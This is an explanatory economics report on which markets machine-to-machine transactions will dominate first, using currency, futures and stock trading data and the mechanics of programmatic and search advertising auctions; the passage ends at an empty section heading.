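# Which markets will first be dominated by machine-to-machine transactions

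## What counts as a machine-to-machine market

A machine-to-machine transaction is a deal in which software decides for both the buyer and the seller and no person approves that particular deal. Such deals are older than current artificial intelligence. In the 1990s, carmakers' computers were already sending orders to suppliers' computers through electronic data interchange (EDI), a system of standard messages for business documents such as orders and invoices. Trading programs now deal with one another all day on financial exchanges. The newer development is the AI agent, a program built on a large language model that chooses its own steps toward a goal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes agents that search for goods, negotiate over them and pay with little or no human involvement. These agents widen the range of markets in which deals might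 be made without people.

Machine-to-machine transactions dominate a market when they make up more than half of its transactions, by number or by value. Which markets reach that threshold first, and when, depends a good deal on how transactions are counted.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for US state legislatures, defines an "automated transaction" as an electronic deal in which nobody ordinarily reviews the acts of "one or both parties". The drafters gave two examples. In one, a customer orders books from a website and the bookseller's machine takes and confirms the order. In the other, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and starts the shipment because the order falls within limits the supplier programmed. Both are automated transactions in law, but only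 the second is machine-to-machine, because a person chose the books in the first. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* provision, which enacts part of the same text, has separate rules for contracts between two "electronic agents" and contracts between an electronic agent and an individual. Much of the evidence cited for machine-to-machine trade is about sales like the bookseller's, in which a person is the buyer.

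### How much a person still decides

A person can be involved in a purchase to four degrees.

1. The person chooses. A reader browses an online bookshop and orders a novel.
2. The person approves the software's choice. A shopping agent fills a basket with the week's groceries; the shopper looks it over and confirms on a phone.
3. The person sets limits in advance. A runner tells an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and the agent buys them while the runner is asleep.
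4. The person sets only a goal. A household wants its heating gas never to run out. Software watches the tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and orders the refill.

The last two count as machine decisions and the first two do not.

The shoe example comes from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for payments by AI agents. AP2 distinguishes "human present" purchases, in which the buyer approves the exact cart and price, from "human not present" purchases, in which the buyer signs an instruction beforehand that has an expiry date. The protocol's first version supported only "human present" purchases. The propane example comes from *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund that describes a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Davidovic and Tourpe add that people typically still review and finalise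 what an agent proposes, which is the second degree. Visa uses a similar sequence: first the user confirms each transaction, then agents complete low-risk purchases within narrow limits, and finally they handle complex purchasing with minimal human input.

For counting, the important distinction is between deals a person must approve and deals software makes within limits the person set in advance. The test is whether the deal goes through if the person does nothing. If a shopper can cancel an order within 24 hours, the software has still made the purchase. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes the same position in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which says a system does not stop being automated merely because a person oversees it. It matters whether the person's review is necessary. If a bank holds an agent's payment until the cardholder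 confirms it, the purchase moves back to the second degree.

Some automatic payments pass the test but still should not count. With a monthly streaming charge, the subscriber fixed the item, the seller and the price at the start, so the software has nothing left to decide. UNCITRAL's drafters avoided the word "decision" for automated systems because it might suggest that the systems have a will of their own. This report uses "decide" only to mean that the software's output, rather than a person, determines whether a particular deal happens or on what terms.

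The same four degrees apply to sellers. A web shop that posts its prices and accepts every order it can fill has set limits in advance, so its side of the sale is already a machine decision. Whether such a sale counts as machine-to-machine depends only on the buyer. Where a salesperson or dispatcher still agrees to each deal, both the buyer's side and the seller's side have to change before the sale counts.

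### One side or both

The one-sided share of a market is the share of transactions in which software makes the decisions on at least one side. The two-sided share is the share in which software makes them on both sides. The two shares can differ greatly, and only the two-sided share shows whether machine-to-machine transactions dominate.

Suppose software decides for a fraction *b* of buyers and a fraction *s* of sellers, and that buyers and sellers meet at random. The chance that a given deal has software on both sides is then the product:

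two-sided share = *b* × *s*

A deal involves no software only when a human buyer happens to meet a human seller, so the one-sided share is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*). If software acts for 80% of buyers and 50% of sellers, the two-sided share is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, while the one-sided share is 90%. It would be correct to report that software takes part in 90% of deals, even though 60% of deals still involve a human decision.

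| Buyers using software | Sellers using software | One-sided share | Two-sided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 71% | 71% | 92% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When the two sides automate equally, the two-sided share is *b*², which passes one half only when *b* passes the square root of one half, about 71%. Each side is therefore mostly automated well before machine-to-machine transactions dominate the market. If every seller uses software, the share of buyers using it need only pass 50%. If fewer than half the sellers use software, machine-to-machine transactions can't dominate the market even if every buyer does.

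The fractions should be weighted by activity. A program that places ten thousand orders matters ten thousand times as much as a person who places one, so *b* should be the share of purchases. A survey of how many firms or households own an agent can overstate or understate that share.

The product also assumes that buyers and sellers meet at random, which is often a poor assumption. A carmaker and its supplier set up EDI together, so software on one side nearly guarantees software on the other. In other markets, programs may exist mainly to serve human customers, so software trades with software less often than chance would suggest. Without the assumption, the two-sided share must still lie between *b* + *s* − 1 and the smaller of *b* and *s*. For the 80% and 50% market, that range is 30% to 50%. For a market with equal sides, the 71% threshold could be as low as 50% or as high as 75%, depending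 on who deals with whom. The product is therefore a default for markets that report each side separately. Records of both sides of each trade, which some currency and futures venues have kept, are better.

### Number, value and things that are not transactions

Machine-to-machine transactions can make up more than half of a market by number but far less than half by value, or the reverse. Suppose that in a market for data, software on both sides completes 900 purchases at one cent each while people make 100 purchases at $50. Machines account for 90% of the deals but about 0.2% of the money. In a market for industrial parts with 40 machine-to-machine orders of $50,000 and 60 human orders of $5,000, machines account for 40% of the deals but 87% of the money. Machines therefore dominate the data market only by number and the parts market only by value. The number of transactions shows how often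 software trades without people, and their value shows how much money people entrust to it. Neither measure is the correct one, so any claim about which market will be dominated first needs to specify which is used.

It is more useful to define a market by what is sold in it, such as freight, advertising space or groceries, than by the method of buying. If the market were defined as purchases through a payment system built for AI agents, agents would make almost all of the purchases from the first day, but that would not show how common such purchases are in the wider economy.

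Several figures cited as signs of machine commerce, including web traffic and the number of messages between agents, do not count transactions. A program can load a price page a thousand times without buying anything. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a consumer's agent asking a caterer's agent whether a menu suits a guest's dietary restriction. In the paper's model, the consumer may inspect many firms but buys from at most one, so agents can easily exchange more messages without producing an extra sale. Even when there is a sale, a person may still sign the contract.

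"AI-influenced sales" mislead more, because they refer to real purchases. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index*, which Visa's merchant-services arm commissioned, surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Of the online shoppers, 48% had used AI to research their most recent purchase. Only 6% of consumers said they would grant an agent full autonomy. Someone who asks a chatbot about headphones and then buys a pair has made the decision themselves, but a sales figure based on the 48% would count that purchase as if the chatbot had made it.

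### Why payment records seldom show a software buyer

In consumer markets, payment records are mostly no use for measuring the buyer's side, because they don't show whether the buyer was a person or a machine. Card systems rest on the assumption, as Mastercard puts it, that a human is present when the payment is authorised or has authorised that specific payment earlier, so there was no reason to record the kind of buyer. ATXP's *Agentic Commerce Statistics 2026* (2026) gives the example of cloud-computing credits, where the card number, merchant category and amount look the same whether a developer or the developer's agent bought them. ATXP sells accounts for AI agents and so has an interest in the subject, but this admission goes against that interest, since ATXP also calls most statistics on agent purchases extrapolations from indirect signals.

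Merchants see little more than the card companies do. Of the 1,185 merchants that PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed, 23% could clearly identify AI-driven traffic and purchases.

There are ways to make agent payments countable, but most are still proposals. Mastercard issues Mastercard Agentic Tokens, payment credentials that tie an AI agent to an individual user, so purchases made with them can in principle be counted, though only on Mastercard's network. AP2's designers want every agent payment to carry a signal that an agent was involved and whether the human was present. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September 2026, but said only that it "may consider" a common "Agentic Transaction Indicator" for future publications. Nobody has to adopt the framework yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes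 Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

Even a universal indicator of the kind EMVCo describes would show only that an agent acted for a consumer, without distinguishing the shopper who approved the grocery basket from the sleeping runner. AP2's flag for human presence comes closer to making that distinction. All of these signals describe only the buyer, so the seller's side has to be inferred. Estimates for consumer markets in 2026 therefore rely on surveys, web traffic and company announcements, and should have wider margins of error than figures from exchanges that log how each order arrived.

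### Rule-based algorithms and AI agents

The software in a machine-to-machine transaction can be a rule-based algorithm or an AI agent. A rule-based algorithm trades by rules or models fixed in advance, such as a supplier's computer that accepts any order within its limits, or a bidding program that prices each advertisement with a statistical model. An AI agent receives an objective and works out the steps. UNCITRAL's guide makes nearly the same distinction, between systems that perform predefined actions and systems that act to achieve predefined objectives, and it names unpredictability as the key feature of the second kind. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that this unpredictability arises because a language model samples its output from a range of probable continuations, so the same instruction can lead to different results on different days. The drafters of the 1999 statute had already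 allowed for programs that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to extend the definition when such programs arrived.

An agent's capability is separate from the degree of human involvement. A crude reordering program from 1995 makes machine decisions in the sense used here because it places orders without human approval, while a very capable agent makes none if a person must approve every purchase.

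Aldridge would probably not agree that the crude program makes decisions. In Aldridge's account, algorithmic trading automated the execution of human decisions, and only the current wave automates the decisions themselves. That fits a program that splits a fund manager's large order into small pieces, though even there software chooses the timing and price of each trade. It is a worse fit for the market-making programs that Aldridge also describes, which post their own prices and trade on them far faster than anyone could follow. Trades by both kinds of program count as machine decisions here because no person approves the individual trades.

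The disagreement does show that the question of which markets come first has two readings. On the broad reading, any software qualifies, and the candidates include markets that automated long before language models existed. UNCITRAL's working sessions noted automated systems in supply chains, programmatic advertising (ad space traded through software) and foreign-exchange trading, mainly for routine, low-risk deals or within frameworks the parties had already agreed. Machine-to-machine transactions may therefore already dominate some markets. On the narrow reading, AI agents must make the decisions on both sides. A shopping agent's purchase from an ordinary web checkout counts only on the broad reading, because the seller's side is a rule-based algorithm. The forecast gives separate answers and dates for the two readings.

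## Currency, futures and stock trading

If any software counts, financial markets are the oldest candidates for machine-to-machine dominance, and the best documented.

### How two programs meet in an order book

Most electronic exchanges run a continuous limit order book, which is a ranked list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose the lowest offer to sell euros is $1.3502 and the highest offer to buy is $1.3500. A trader who wants euros can post a new offer to buy and wait for somebody to accept it, which traders call making, or pay $1.3502 and get the euros immediately, which they call taking. According to Aldridge, the exchange processes each order as soon as it arrives. Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

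No step in this procedure needs a person. Euros are interchangeable, so there is nothing to inspect, and an order specifies little more than whether to buy or sell, the price and the quantity. Two companies have to set up EDI together, but an order book lets programs from firms that have never dealt with each other trade thousands of times a day.

Trading programs do not have to be sophisticated. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders bid at random, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. Their market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders, while a market of random traders without the rule was less efficient. Aldridge takes this to mean that a market's efficiency depends more on its rules than on the skill of its traders. If so, that would help explain why trading programs took hold long before language models existed.

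### Currency dealing on EBS

The best early record of whether a human or a computer was on each side of a trade comes from Electronic Broking Services (EBS), a platform on which banks traded currencies with one another. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) uses EBS transaction data from autumn 2003 to December 2007 for euro-dollar, dollar-yen and euro-yen. The minimum trade on this wholesale market was one million euros or dollars. Traders could type instructions on an EBS keyboard or, with EBS's approval, connect a computer directly. EBS logged which method was used for every instruction, so the researchers did not have to infer it.

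Trades in the log fall into four types, depending on whether a human or a computer posted the price and whether a human or a computer took it. An earlier version of the paper by Chaboud and colleagues gives each type's average percentage of trading volume for September to November 2007.

| | Euro-dollar | Dollar-yen | Euro-yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts, human takes | 46.1 | 43.5 | 20.9 |
| Computer posts, human takes | 22.5 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
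| Human posts, computer takes | 23.0 | 24.9 | 37.3 |
| Computer posts, computer takes | 8.3 | 10.5 | 22.3 |

Computer trading on EBS started from almost nothing in late 2003. By the end of 2007, computers were on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen volume and about 80% of euro-yen volume. In euro-dollar and dollar-yen, the two larger pairs, computers were on both sides of only 10 to 15% of volume.

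If computers were on at least one side of 60% of trading volume and on both sides of 12%, they were on exactly one side of the other 48%. They therefore accounted for half the sides in that 48% and all the sides in the 12%, which is 24% plus 12%, or 36% of all sides. After four years of very fast growth, people still made nearly two thirds of the decisions in a market where most trades involved a computer.

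Chaboud and colleagues also found that computers traded with each other less than random matching would predict. EBS suits this test because its matching system treated people and computers alike, and traders did not learn what kind of counterparty they had until the trade was complete. If matching were random, computers and humans would take prices from human makers and computer makers in the same proportions. In euro-dollar in autumn 2007, however, computers took 2.8 times as much volume from humans as from other computers, while humans took only 2.0 times as much from humans as from computers. All three currency pairs showed the same pattern on more than 95% of days.

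Chaboud and colleagues favour the explanation that computers traded with each other less than chance predicts because their programs were too alike. One of the first strategies in this market was triangular arbitrage. When the euro-yen price is inconsistent with the euro-dollar and dollar-yen prices, a trader can turn dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with more dollars. Many programs watched for the same discrepancy and sent the same order at the same moment, and two buy orders can't be matched with each other. The shortfall was largest in euro-yen, which fits this explanation, but Chaboud and colleagues concede that this is not proof. If computers trade with each other less than chance predicts, so do humans, and similar strategies among the humans could produce the same numbers.

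Whatever the cause, it had little effect on the share of trades with computers on both sides. Multiplying the computers' share of posted prices by their share of taken prices predicts 9.7% for euro-dollar, 11.2% for dollar-yen and 24.9% for euro-yen, while the actual figures were 8.3%, 10.5% and 22.3%. The lack of variety among the programs lowered the share by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, so the simple product is a reasonable guide even where its assumption of random matching fails.

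### Futures, contract by contract

None of the three pairs on EBS had reached machine-to-machine dominance when the data ended. Futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, have a longer and more recent record. Researchers at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, have published three studies of trading on CME Group's exchanges. The latest, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), extends the series to October 2018. It divides volume into trades with an automated order on both sides, on one side, and on neither. The remaining volume is non-electronic and consists of trades in the old pits and large blocks that two parties negotiate directly. The figures below are percentages of all contracts traded, so within each market they reflect the value traded more closely than the number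 of deals.

| Contract | Both sides automated, 2014–16 | Both sides automated, 2016–18 | At least one side automated, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 77.7 | 80.0 | 97.1 |
| Euro | 66.3 | 69.4 | 94.5 |
| S&P 500 share index (E-mini) | 50.6 | 55.3 | 90.4 |
| 10-year US Treasury note | 48.0 | 54.9 | 90.4 |
| Crude oil | 38.1 | 49.9 | 88.9 |
| Live cattle | 22.1 | 37.0 | 83.7 |
| Corn | 23.1 | 29.0 | 75.9 |

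Each period runs from November to October. Of the 19 contracts Haynes and Roberts list, seven had machines on both sides of more than half of trading in the first period, and twelve did in the second. Copper's share rose from 32% to 52% between the two periods. So machine-to-machine transactions already dominated several large markets a decade ago, and their share in currency futures was well above one half. All of these trades predate AI agents, so they count only under the broad reading.

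The same figures can be used to check the rule that, if both sides are equally automated, each must be about 71% automated before machines dominate. In the S&P 500 contract in 2014–16, automated orders made up 70.3% of buying and selling volume combined, and trades with automated orders on both sides made up 50.6% of volume. For crude oil two years later, the shares were 69.4% and 49.9%. In both contracts, the machine-to-machine share reached about half at almost exactly the level of automation that random matching predicts. Programs traded with each other slightly more than chance predicts, whereas on EBS they did so slightly less.

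In a second study, CFTC (2019) staff counted how people and programs entered orders in 30 futures contracts between 2013 and 2018, and found that the automated share had risen. Gizmodo reported that automation now accounted for the "vast majority" of trades in all eight groups of markets, with livestock lowest and the only group below 70%, but these figures were shares of orders. If programs entered less than 70% of livestock orders on each side, and orders were matched at random, programs would be on both sides of less than 49% of trades. Most livestock trades therefore probably still involved a person on at least one side.

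### Why currencies came before cattle

Haynes and Roberts don't test why some contracts automated sooner, but their figures rule out two simple explanations. Trading volume doesn't explain it, because corn traded more than twice as many contracts as the yen but was the least automated of the 19. A lack of electronic venues doesn't explain cattle's low automation either, because 99.6% of livestock volume in 2016–18 was electronic.

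The kind of trade seems to matter more. Many futures traders deal in spreads, using a single order to buy a contract that expires in one month and sell one that expires in another. People still handle much of this trading. In the S&P 500 contract, 77% of ordinary volume was automated, but only 32% of spread volume was. Trades with a spread on both sides made up 44% of electronic volume in live cattle and 6% in the yen.

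The customers also differ. Manual trading by accounts that each contributed less than 0.5% of a day's volume made up 30% of live cattle volume and 8% of yen volume. Currencies were also easier to automate at first, because the price of one pair can be calculated from the prices of two others. A program that trades cattle has no such formula. It has to estimate how feed costs, herd sizes and the weather will affect prices, or limit itself to making markets for people who already have a view. The point about price formulas is inferred from the EBS study; Haynes and Roberts did not measure it.

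The gap was closing by 2018. Trading between two programs rose 67% in two years in live cattle, the largest proportional rise of any contract in the study. Because trades between a program and a person hardly declined in farm products, Haynes and Roberts suggest that a fairly large share of manual traders had switched to automated systems.

Every trade in CME's electricity futures between 2014 and 2018 was non-electronic, so none was automated. The same was true of almost all trades in coal futures. Both are standardised products that sophisticated companies trade in bulk, so the lack of automation suggests that an electronic order book with enough orders in it is close to a precondition for this kind of automation. The figures do not cover the exchanges where generators and battery operators sell power for delivery within a day.

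### Middlemen and the count of transactions

Programs account for so much futures volume partly because they resell what they buy, often within seconds. Haynes and Roberts found that in the S&P 500 contract, purchases and sales that automated accounts reversed within a minute made up about 65% of all large-account volume. Those that manual accounts reversed made up about 1%.

This affects what the two-sided share means. Suppose one pension fund sells a contract and another buys it, and the contract passes through three trading firms' programs on the way. Even if people at both funds place their orders by hand, two of the four transactions are between programs. With only one trading firm in the middle, none would be. Markets with chains of fast resellers therefore reach the threshold sooner than markets in which buyers consume what they buy, and part of finance's lead over other markets comes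 from reselling rather than from a greater willingness to let software decide.

### Stocks

Algorithmic trading in US shares also began early, in the 1990s according to Chaboud and colleagues. There are no data for shares as good as the EBS log or the CFTC's three-way split, and the most quoted figures cover only high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to post prices and exploit brief discrepancies. Industry estimates for 2009 and 2010 put such firms at half or more of US share volume, with a peak of around 60%. By 2012 the usual estimate had fallen to about half.

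These estimates are weak evidence in either direction. High-frequency trading has no settled legal definition, so analysts tend to classify whole firms as high-frequency traders and count everything those firms do. This leaves out the programs brokers use to split up large orders, even though those programs also make trading decisions, so a fall in the high-frequency share need not mean that people are handling more of the volume. It is also seldom clear whether an estimate measures high-frequency firms' share of all buying and selling or the share of trades with such a firm on at least one side. The same figure implies a very different share of trades with such firms on both sides, depending on which was measured. Brokers' programs handle so much of the remaining volume that US exchanges' order books probably passed the threshold years ago, but the published estimates can't establish it.

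Other researchers have used the flow of electronic messages as a proxy for algorithmic trading because they lacked a better measure. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange recently processed more than a trillion messages in one day, for the third time in its history. But most messages on an exchange are new orders, changes and cancellations, and relatively few end in a trade.

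India has better numbers, because its National Stock Exchange (NSE) publishes how investors trade. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* reports that by the end of February 2025, algorithms made roughly 54% of trades by value in the exchange's cash market, where investors buy and sell the shares themselves. People had traded most of the value there until 2023–24. In derivatives, algorithms had been in the majority for most of a decade. *Algos Take Over*, a summary of NSE data by the trading site NiftyTrader, puts the algorithmic share at 57% for the cash market in April 2025 and nearly 70% for futures and options in the year to March 2025.

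*Trading with machine* takes this to mean that machines dominate every segment. That is right for their share of activity, but the share of trades with machines on both sides could be much lower. If 57% is the algorithms' share of all buying and selling in the cash market, random matching would put them on both sides of about 32% of trades, though the true figure could be anywhere between 14% and 57%. If 57% is instead the share of trades with an algorithm on at least one side, random matching gives about 12%. In futures and options, where the reported figure is nearly 70%, random matching under the first interpretation would put algorithms on both sides of just under half of trades. Most trades in India's cash market most likely still involve a person.

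Newer figures on who trades in India support the same conclusion. Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in the NSE's monthly review *Market Pulse*, attribute 33.1% of cash turnover between April and June 2026 to individuals and 33.9% to firms trading with their own money. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* puts individuals' adoption of algorithms in single-digit percentages and the algorithms' share at the rival exchange BSE at around 40%. If nearly all of the individuals' third of turnover is manual, algorithms can't get much beyond two thirds of the market until ordinary investors start using them. Two thirds is not quite enough for machine-to-machine trades to dominate when algorithms have equal shares of buying and selling.

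Orders from computers that trading firms keep in the exchange's own data centre are almost certainly placed by software. Their share of cash turnover grew to a record 43.4% in the early months of the financial year that began in April 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a summary of that month's review. This figure is a minimum estimate of the algorithms' share.

*On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that dealer-led systems in India fell from more than 60% of cash turnover in the year to March 2015 to about 25% in the year to March 2026. This decline is not in itself evidence of automation, because dealers who take orders by telephone have lost business to phone apps as well as to programs. An investor who taps "buy" on an app still makes the decision, even though no dealer is involved.

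Order-book data are also limited because a lot of share trading takes place elsewhere. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA*, an article on figures from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that central order books accounted for just 27% of UK share trading by value in October 2026. Some of the other 73% is automated too, but even if programs were on both sides of every order-book trade in London, that alone would not make machine-to-machine transactions dominant in UK shares by value.

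### Whether crashes reversed automation

Even the flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not push people back into trading. US share prices and share-index futures plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Aldridge and Chaboud et al. both cite research which found that fast trading programs did not trigger the crash but made it worse by withdrawing from the market as conditions deteriorated.

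Automated trading shows no lasting decline in the S&P 500 futures contract, which was at the centre of that crash. Programs were on both sides of 50.6% of its volume in 2014–16 and 55.3% in the next two years. The CFTC series begins in November 2012, so automated trading may have dipped in the first two years after the crash. Estimates of high-frequency trading in US shares did fall in those years, but from a peak before the crash, and the fall is usually attributed to calmer markets and more competition, which had cut the firms' profits. Regulators responded to the crash with controls on trading systems but did not require people to approve trades.

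The EBS data cover a smaller shock on 16 August 2007, when the yen jumped against the dollar in two bursts. In both, computers as a group sold dollars aggressively, mostly to humans. Yet computers were involved in 57% of dollar-yen volume that autumn, compared with an average of 42% over 2006 and 2007. When programs pulled back from this market, they did so briefly. In the minute when the monthly US employment report came out, the most influential scheduled news for these currencies, computers posted a somewhat smaller share of the prices that others traded on, but over the following hour they posted a larger share than usual.

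The only clear fall in two-sided trading in the CFTC study was in futures on the Nasdaq 100 share index, where the two-sided share dropped from 60.1% in 2014–16 to 54.4% in 2016–18, mostly in the first half of 2017. Total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts over the same period. Trading between programs therefore grew by about a fifth, while trading that involved at least one person grew by about half. Machine-to-machine trading lost share because people joined the market faster than programs did, not because of a crash.

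## Advertising auctions

Software has to act for both the buyer and the seller in every real-time advertising auction. Each auction sells a single view of an ad while the page around it loads, and bids are due within about 100 milliseconds, so people can't type in bids the way they can still type orders into a financial exchange. It is less clear how much advertising is sold through these auctions, because the most quoted statistics on automated advertising also include deals that people negotiate.

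Display ads, such as banners and videos on web pages and in apps, were first sold through such deals. The first banner ad appeared in 1994, according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2016). Before the major exchanges adopted real-time bidding in 2009, publishers sold more than 40% of ad views through contracts agreed in advance. They sold the leftover views through middlemen called ad networks, according to *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (2013).

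### One auction, step by step

Suppose someone opens an article about Lisbon on a travel site.

1. The page has an empty space for an ad. The publisher's software, called a supply-side platform, offers that one view to an ad exchange, or to several.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to demand-side platforms, the programs that buy for advertisers. The request describes the page, the device and the reader.
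3. Each demand-side platform can look up more data about the reader. It estimates what the view is worth to each of its advertisers and holds an internal auction to choose which bid to send.
4. The exchange rejects bids below the publisher's minimum price and picks the highest of the rest. If the supply-side platform asked several exchanges, it compares their winners.
5. The exchange notifies the winner, the ad appears, and the advertiser owes the price. A tracker records whether the reader clicks or buys.

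The time limit exists because readers dislike slow pages, as *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) explains. Advertisers and their agencies rent demand-side platforms from companies such as Amazon and The Trade Desk, while publishers use supply-side platforms such as PubMatic's. Some companies work for both sides. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google, and in April 2025 a federal court found that it had illegally monopolised two markets on the publishers' side, one for the software that manages a website's ad space and one for the exchanges that auction it.

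Suppose three advertisers want to show the Lisbon reader an ad. Each advertiser's software multiplies the estimated chance of a sale by the profit from that sale. The numbers are invented, and prices are per thousand views, as is usual in the industry.

| Advertiser | Chance of a sale | Profit per sale | Value of 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | 0.05% | $24 | $12 |
| Airline | 0.03% | $30 | $9 |
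| Shoe shop | 0.10% | $5 | $5 |

Under second-price rules, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The hotel chain's software bids $12 per thousand views, wins and pays $9, or 0.9 cents for this one view. A lower bid would not have reduced the price and might have lost the auction. Bidding above $12 would have risked paying more than the view is worth. An advertiser therefore does best by bidding what the view is worth to it.

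Under first-price rules, the winner pays its own bid, so a bid of $12 would leave the hotel chain with no gain. Its software has to guess what the others will bid. If past auctions suggest that $8 wins 30% of the time, $9.50 wins 70% and $11 wins 90%, the expected gains are $1.20, $1.75 and $0.90, so the software bids $9.50. It wins even if the airline bids its full $9, and it pays 50 cents more per thousand than under second-price rules.

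First-price bidding can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues describe two advertisers who outbid each other by small amounts until the one with the lower valuation gives up. The other then lowers its bid to the minimum price, and the two start outbidding each other again. Google nevertheless moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and bidding software can now read which rule applies from a field in the standard bid request. Under either rule, no person at the hotel chain or the travel site sees this sale before it happens.

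### What counts as programmatic

The usual measure of automation in this market is the programmatic share of display spending, which the research company EMARKETER has estimated for years.

| Year | Market | Programmatic share of display spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Worldwide | 51.7% |
| 2016 | United States | 67.0% |
| 2017 | United States | 78.0% |
| 2020 | United States | 84.5% |
| 2025 | United States | about 92% |
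| 2026 | Worldwide | 90.0% |

The worldwide figures, which start in 2014, come from Mitchell-Wolf's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* (2025). The US figures come from eMarketer's *More Than Two-Thirds of US Digital Display Ad Spending Is Bought Programmatically* (2016), two of its forecasts reprinted in HispanicAd's *Programmatic Advertising Estimates* (2017) and *US Digital Display Advertising Is Weathering the Storm* (2020), and EMARKETER's *FAQ on programmatic advertising*. All the figures are estimates based on company revenues, interviews and other firms' research, not counts of sales. The table mixes worldwide and US figures, so the dip at the end does not mean that automation declined.

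The definition matters more than these margins of error. EMARKETER's *Advertisers Keep Following the Signal Into Walled Gardens* (2026) defines programmatic ads as those "transacted or fulfilled via automation". The word "fulfilled" lets in sales that people negotiated and software merely delivered. Programmatic spending includes four kinds of sale:

- In the open exchange, any buyer can bid for each view.
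- In a private marketplace, the publisher invites a few buyers to bid for each view.
- In a preferred deal, one buyer and one seller fix a price, but the buyer doesn't commit to a quantity.
- In a programmatic guaranteed deal, they fix both the price and the number of views.

The first two are real-time bidding and the last two are "programmatic direct". When programmatic spending passed half of the worldwide market, real-time auctions made up a much smaller share. They accounted for 19% of US display spending in 2013, according to *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (2014).

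The auctions' share of programmatic spending has since fallen. In 2017, real-time bidding accounted for 44% of US programmatic display spending and direct deals for 56%. Bourne's *US Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Ad Tech Trends H2 2026* puts the direct share for 2026 at 76.3%, or 50.4% without social networks. The two figures differ because EMARKETER (2026) counts ads on social networks as direct.

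Social networks account for about 52% of programmatic spending. Auctions outside them make up 23.7% of all programmatic spending and 49.6% of programmatic spending outside social networks, so the part outside social networks is 23.7 ÷ 49.6, or about 48% of the total.

| Part of US programmatic spending, 2026 | Share | How the sale happens |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks | about 52% | Mostly auctions inside one company's platform |
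| Direct deals elsewhere | about 24% | People agree the price, and sometimes the quantity |
| Real-time bidding elsewhere | about 24% | Software bids for each view and accepts the bid |

"Direct" is a misleading label for the largest part. When a shop advertises on Facebook, it usually sets a budget and an audience, and Facebook's software auctions each ad space in a user's feed to advertisers. The main difference from an exchange is that one company owns the ad space, the auction and the bidding software.

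In the second part, people still do much of the bargaining. Advertisers who buy directly want to know where their ads will run, and publishers want to keep their relationships with large customers. These concerns have also moved money from open to private auctions. According to EMARKETER, more than 91% of US programmatic display spending now goes through private marketplaces and direct deals rather than the open exchange.

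### Automated bidding in search advertising

Search engines auction ads too, each time someone types a query. With manual bidding, the advertiser sets a maximum price per click for each keyword and has to keep revising those bids as new searches appear. With automated bidding, the advertiser sets only a goal and some limits. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, 2021) gives the example of an advertiser that sets a daily budget and an average cost per sale. The software then bids to get as many sales as possible within those limits.

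Take a furniture shop willing to pay an average of $20 in advertising per sale. The software predicts that 5% of clicks from the search "teak garden table" will lead to a sale, but only 1% of clicks from "garden ideas". Multiplying by $20 gives bids of $1.00 and 20 cents a click. If the shop wins the first kind of click for only 70 cents, each of those sales costs $14. The $6 saved leaves room to bid higher elsewhere and still average $20. The rule is

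bid = (*T* + *k*) × *p*

where *T* is the target cost per sale, *p* is the predicted chance that a click leads to a sale, and *k* is an extra amount that uses up the savings. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, show that with the right *k* this rule wins the same clicks as a buyer who knew every price in advance. The result holds for auctions in which bidding one's true valuation is best, such as the second-price auction above. In practice the software has to estimate *k* from past data and keep correcting it. A budget limit works in a similar way: when spending runs ahead of schedule, the software lowers all its bids.

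Google researchers wrote both papers, and neither gives the share of advertisers who use automated bidding. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) calls it a "predominant tool" but gives no percentage either. The missing figure matters little here, because advertisers who bid manually also set a limit in advance. With automated bidding, they set a goal instead.

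It also raises a problem that the trading programs on EBS did not have. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the advertising platform may own the bidding software. In that case, the furniture shop relies on the seller's program to hold down the price the seller receives. The sale is still machine-to-machine, because software decides for both sides.

### Whether machines already dominate

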